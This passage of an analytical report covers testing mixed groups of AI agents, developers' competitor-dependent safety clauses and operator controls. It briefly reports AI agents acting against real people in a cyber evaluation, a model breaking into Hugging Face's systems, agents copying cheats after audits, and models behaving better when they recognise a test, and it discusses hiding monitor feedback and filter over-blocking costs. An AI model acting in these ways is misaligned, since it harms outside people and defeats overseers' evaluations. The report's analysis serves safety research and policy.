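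The price of malice measures how much damage malicious agents do to the selfish agents in a group. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced it as the selfish agents' total cost in the worst equilibrium with b malicious agents, divided by their total cost in the worst equilibrium with none. A value of 1 means that the malicious agents make no difference.

*On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (Schmid, 2007) describes a network in which each computer's owner can pay for protection against a virus or risk infection. Malicious owners pretend to have protection. If the other owners don't know about them, the price of malice is at least 1. But it can fall below 1 if the others know and prepare for the worst case, because more of them then buy protection. Testers could look for this effect by warning some groups that one member may be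 unreliable.

Experiments can only approximate the ratio, because real agents may not be in equilibrium and a risky partner may not intend harm. A rough version compares agents' average loss from their initial 40 units with and without the partner. One Qwen agent raised the Gemini agents' average loss from 20 to 30.8 units, a ratio of 1.54. A Grok agent that joined five Qwen agents lowered the Qwen agents' average loss from 37.8 to 26.5 units, a ratio of 0.70.

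### Too many possible groups

The number of different groups grows quickly with the number of models. If seats are interchangeable, m models can fill n seats in

(n + m − 1)! / [n! × (m − 1)!]

ways. Five models can fill six seats in 210 ways, and twenty models can do so in 177,100. With ten games at each of three risk levels, as in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, that comes to 6,300 games for five models and 5.3 million for twenty. Each game of that study requires 60 decisions, so the larger test would need about 319 million.

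The study covered the 55 of the 210 groups that contain one or two models. The other 155 contain at least three, and mixtures of that kind were hardest for the Hanabi agents.

Testers can run fewer tests by trying only single replacements, in which one copy in a group of six identical models is swapped for a different model. Five models give 20 such combinations, and twenty give 380. Testers can also draw groups at random. If 1 percent of all possible groups fail badly, 300 random draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, however many groups there are. But with twenty models, only about 0.2 percent of possible groups are single replacements, so random draws would rarely test one, and it is best to use both methods.

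Scripted partners require even fewer pairings, because each model needs to meet only a few fixed scripts. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used four scripts, which would mean 80 pairings for twenty models. Researchers can also calculate the best reply to a script exactly. In the study's 1,000 scripted games, the models played that reply in only 186, and in all of those the best reply was to pay an equal share. But a script can't be persuaded or deterred, so it may overstate the harm from an agent that would respond to its partners.

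### What could make the results misleading

Prompt wording can matter more than the choice of model. One rewording that kept every rule of the shared-fund game cut Grok's average payment from 35.1 units to 20.6. In another version with no risk of disaster, Claude Haiku paid an average of 18.0 units and Gemini 19.9, although paying couldn't benefit anyone. Adding to the prompt that only the agent's own final cash mattered cut these averages to 0.3 and 1.4. Testers should use several wordings and report the range.

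A model may also misunderstand the game, like the small model in the race experiment that could recite the rules but couldn't work out their consequences. A quiz before the game catches only some of these cases. In the shared-fund study, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the more profitable of two strategies at each risk level, but their payments hardly changed with the risk.

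It is better to check for actions that can't help anyone. When its five partners always contributed the maximum, Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average after the group had met its target. Neither a taste for risk nor concern for the others can explain those contributions. Grok may have failed to track the total, which the prompt didn't show.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends giving agents no feedback from the systems that monitor them, because it could reveal what the evaluators are looking for. Testers could also present the same payoffs both as an abstract game and as ordinary work, such as sharing a rate-limited service. A large difference in behaviour between the two versions would be a warning sign, though the wording could also cause it.

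Realistic tests need strong containment, especially when one agent is deliberately reckless. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

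Ten games per group are enough to detect a collapse but not a rare disaster. A group that fails 26 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all ten. Testers would need about 300 games without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

Results also go out of date when a developer updates a model. If one of five models changes, 126 of the 210 possible groups contain the new version. Testers who use four scripted partners would repeat only four pairings, so scripts are a practical first check after each update. They could then repeat the single replacements that had come closest to failure.

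### Who runs cross-lab tests?

Independent researchers have published several cross-lab tests, and the company Emergence AI ran the simulated town that mixed four developers' models. In their report on the town, Akkil and colleagues describe such mixed populations as rare. No leading AI lab or government institute seems to have publicly reported a test that puts several labs' models in one group, though some may run such tests privately. ORBIT is suitable software for these tests. It is free to use and builds on Inspect, AISI's own testing tool.

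## What this implies for deployment standards

Tests can identify which agent does the most damage to a group, but the right response depends on how the damage happens. A minimum standard for every developer would help against an intruder who looks for the weakest safeguard, but it would do little for a group where nobody reports a flaw because each agent expects another to do it.

| What determines the group's result | Remedy |
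|---|---|
| The lowest contributor (weakest-link) | A minimum standard that covers nearly everyone, with help for those least able to meet it |
| The highest contributor (best-shot) | Payment for one or a few capable providers |
| Whether the total reaches a target (threshold) | More capacity than the group strictly needs |
| The most reckless competitor (a race) | A limit that binds all competitors at once |
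| What agents see others do (copying) | Isolation of the reckless agent and penalties that others can see |

Some problems, such as software flaws, need two remedies. If one team finds a flaw and writes a patch, everyone can use it, so it makes sense to fund a few good teams. But each organisation has to install the patch itself, and attackers look for those that haven't. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes equipping security teams to find and fix weaknesses, and having governments require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control.

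Paying a provider also solves the volunteer's dilemma. In the earlier example, raising the alarm cost an agent a tenth of what each agent gained from it. Ten agents that choose independently each keep 90 percent of that gain on average. If they split the cost of paying one agent to do it, each keeps 99 percent. A second provider is worth adding if it catches flaws the first one misses.

Spare capacity protects a group from a member that contributes too little, but it can also let that member profit, as happened with a Qwen agent among Claude Haiku agents. A service that keeps capacity in reserve should therefore charge more for use above a fair share.

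When agents copy one another, warnings should come before the system has accepted a cheat. Penalties should come with isolation, so that other agents can't read the working method, since many agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even after an audit had penalised it.

### Nine developers out of ten

Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and each developer's safeguards block 40 percent of attempts at misuse. A new standard requires them to block 90 percent. Some attackers seek out the developer with the weakest safeguards, while the rest pick a developer at random. The table gives the share of attempts that succeed.

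| | No attackers search | Half search | All search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers block 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nine block 90%, one blocks 40% | 15% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Nine block 99%, one blocks 40% | 6.9% | 33.5% | 60% |
| All ten block 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all attackers search for the weakest system, the weakest-link rule applies strictly. Raising nine of the ten developers to a 90 percent block rate, or even 99 percent, still leaves 60 percent of attempts successful. Raising the tenth to 90 percent as well cuts that to 10 percent.

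Partial coverage helps if only half the attackers compare developers. Each of the first nine developers to comply reduces successful attempts by 2.5 percentage points, and the tenth reduces them by 27.5. If no attackers compare developers, the first nine provide most of the benefit, and raising those nine to 99 percent is better than bringing in the tenth. Once about 6 percent of attackers compare developers, bringing in the tenth is no longer the worse option, so near-complete coverage can be the priority even when most attackers never compare.

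The example assumes that the ten models are equally useful to an attacker. If the tenth model were so limited that only one in five unblocked attempts worked, an attacker would succeed 12 percent of the time with that model and 10 percent with the others. Exempting its developer would do little harm until the model became as capable as the others.

### Helping the least able developer

A developer may fall below the standard because it can't afford to meet it. In 2002, the economists Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler examined whether the richer members of a weakest-link group should give poorer members money or provide protection directly.

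Giving a developer money and providing safeguards for it can lead to the same level of safeguards. Suppose the tenth developer has a budget of 100 and always wants to devote a fifth of its resources to safeguards. A cash gift of 20 raises its safeguards from 20 to 24. If the others provide safeguards worth 20 instead, the developer can cut its own spending on safeguards to 4 and use the savings elsewhere, so the total is again 24.

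Matching works better. If the others add one unit for each unit the developer spends, and the developer still spends 20, it gets safeguards worth 40 and the others again pay 20. Direct help also has an advantage when donors can provide it cheaply, for instance by sharing a filter they have already built. None of this will persuade a developer that can afford safeguards but doesn't want them.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* why developers may provide too little safety. A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little and rely on others.

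Some states may gain so much from a public good that they would provide it even if nobody else contributed. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a privileged group. This could work well for safety research, which one state can fund and publish for everyone. It works less well where safety depends on the weakest developer, because a state that makes its own developers careful still has to persuade, pay or compel the others.

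Sharing safety methods can also have drawbacks. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work advances AI capabilities or requires advanced capabilities to use. A leading developer might therefore be reluctant to give its best methods to the developer that most needs them.

### When a competitor releases without comparable safeguards

Leading developers acknowledge this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases, without comparable safeguards, a system whose capabilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

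OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even without using this clause, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a deployment is safe enough.

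The clause may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that another, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors. In the first two, the term "highly capable" means able to automate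 AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
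| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

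The second commitment resembles the strategy of a player in the minimum-effort game who chooses high effort only if everyone else does. It no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If each of four competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of demonstrating strong safety, the chance that all four do so is only 41 percent.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted them. It described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and noted that certain measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

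### Do these clauses let the least careful developer set the pace?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful developer can make the world less safe by stopping alone. If that developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Polborn's race model supports part of this argument, because in that model one player's restraint achieves nothing while a rival keeps taking as much risk as before.

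Supporters also argue that the older promises were weaker than they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.

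GovAI, a research organisation, nevertheless worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic no longer rules out releasing a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. OpenAI's clause had drawn criticism a year earlier (Fortune, 2025).

The example with ten developers shows how the objection could be right even if every company follows its clause. Suppose half the attackers search, nine developers block 90 percent of attempts and the tenth blocks 40 percent, so 37.5 percent of attempts succeed. If one of the nine starts blocking only 41 percent, the success rate rises to about 40 percent. That developer could argue that the overall risk has barely changed and that its safeguards are still better than the weakest. If all nine make the same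 argument and lower their safeguards to 41 percent, nearly 60 percent of attempts succeed, about as many as before there was a standard.

Developers could avoid this by estimating what would happen if every competitor made the same adjustment. A clause requiring safeguards to stay just above the weakest developer's prevents developers from competing to go below that level, but it doesn't stop them all from dropping to it.

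A company can slow down alone despite competitive pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused deployment training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 percent more computing power.

With a fixed supply of chips, that overhead leaves about 83 percent as much computing power for training. Suppose two developers are otherwise equal, and their chances of winning a race depend on this computing power in the same way that the chances of winning Polborn's contest with α = 3 depend on recklessness. If only one developer adopts the monitoring, it wins 37 percent of the time. If both adopt it, each wins half the time.

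Many people in the industry want a common limit for this reason. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. According to a summary of the plan, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before they passed each agreed capability threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would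 pass the check, so it isn't yet clear how much the proposal would restrain developers.

### What the rules require when companies' agents meet

Most existing rules cover each developer's models separately. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing mixed populations. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to consider whether serious risks could arise from a model colluding, conflicting or coordinating poorly with other AI systems. But the code doesn't prescribe how agents from different providers should treat one another.

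OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company handles serious risks under the EU's AI Act and a California law, likewise covers models that OpenAI has deployed. In the United States, the 2026 access arrangements let the government examine a new model before release. Access alone doesn't require anyone to test that model with other developers' agents, so a review could miss failures that appear only in mixed groups. Governments could close this gap by adding a few tests in which they replace one agent in a group with a different one.

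Common measurements would make such results easier to compare. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for them, and for shared procedures for reporting incidents. Reid and colleagues identify what is missing for agents, including methods for evaluating groups of agents and standards for establishing an agent's identity.

### Controls that an operator can apply

An organisation that runs agents can't wait for all of this. Reid and colleagues sort its options by how much common governance the agents have:

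- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure where no central authority governs them all.

An insurer can replace a reckless agent in its own claims system. A marketplace can set a minimum standard and exclude agents that don't meet it, but each member depends on the others to enforce the rules. On the open internet, an organisation can control only its own agent and what that agent is exposed to. Reid and colleagues therefore consider a case where the organisation tightly restricts what its agent may do there.

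Restricting permissions can change how the agents' choices combine. If ten agents share one password to a database, an intruder who gets it from the most careless agent can reach every record. If each agent has its own password to a different tenth of the records, the same intruder can reach only a tenth. That agent's carelessness no longer determines how well the other records are protected.

Usage limits can work similarly. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and has 50 users. If each user is limited to 40 requests per second, one aggressive agent can take at most 4 percent of the capacity, and it would take more than 25 users at their limits to overload the service. The service has to make sure one user's limit doesn't apply to everyone, as GitHub's April outage showed.

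A limit per user also depends on knowing who each user is. An agent that opens 25 accounts could take all 1,000 requests. Reliable identities would let the service apply one limit to all accounts with the same owner, and would let other operators recognise an agent that has broken the rules elsewhere. Without them, an excluded agent can escape the penalty by opening a new account under another name.

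Human approval is another option. Reid and colleagues explain that the software around a language model can pause the agent until someone approves an action, but they warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight. If 100 agents each request 20 approvals an hour, and a reviewer can check 60, the operator needs 34 reviewers. One reviewer would be enough if only the 3 percent of actions that are hardest to undo required approval.

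### Outsiders, small developers and the cost of caution

A minimum standard can't protect a group from developers it doesn't cover. Open-weight models are hard to cover because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it and may be able to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's proposal to include hosting services would extend a standard to open-weight models that run on those services, but not to models that people run on their own computers.

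The standard may also not cover foreign developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on US companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have less capable US models whose outputs they could use to train their own, and less advanced algorithms and models to steal.

How well delaying the leader works depends on how much the followers rely on it. Suppose a US company would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and a foreign follower in 18, and a US rule delays the US company by six months. If the follower depends entirely on copying the leader, it also arrives six months later, at 24 months. If it makes progress independently, both arrive at 18 months. In either case, the delay doesn't improve the follower's safeguards, so its value depends on what others do with the extra time.

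Another objection to applying the same rules to every developer is that they would burden small companies more. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Large companies could therefore gain from rules they claim are burdensome, and several of the proposals for common standards come from large companies or their employees. Blomquist and colleagues raise a related concern about countries, that safety requirements could limit the use of AI to reduce poverty and could deepen existing inequalities.

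Anthropic recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must provide risk analyses. But an exemption based on company size could exempt the developer attackers are looking for, because a small company may have a very capable model. It is safer to base the exemption on what the model can do, and help small developers pay for safeguards once their models are capable enough to need them.

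Stricter safeguards also affect legitimate users. Suppose 100 out of every million requests to a model are harmful. One filter blocks 90 of them and 2 percent of legitimate requests. A stricter filter blocks 99 harmful requests and 5 percent of legitimate ones. The stricter filter blocks nine more harmful requests but also about 30,000 more legitimate ones, or over 3,300 for each additional harmful request blocked.

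If the nine attackers can go to a developer with weaker safeguards, the stricter filter hurts legitimate users without making anyone safer. If every developer adopts it, the burden on legitimate users could be reasonable for requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for spam.
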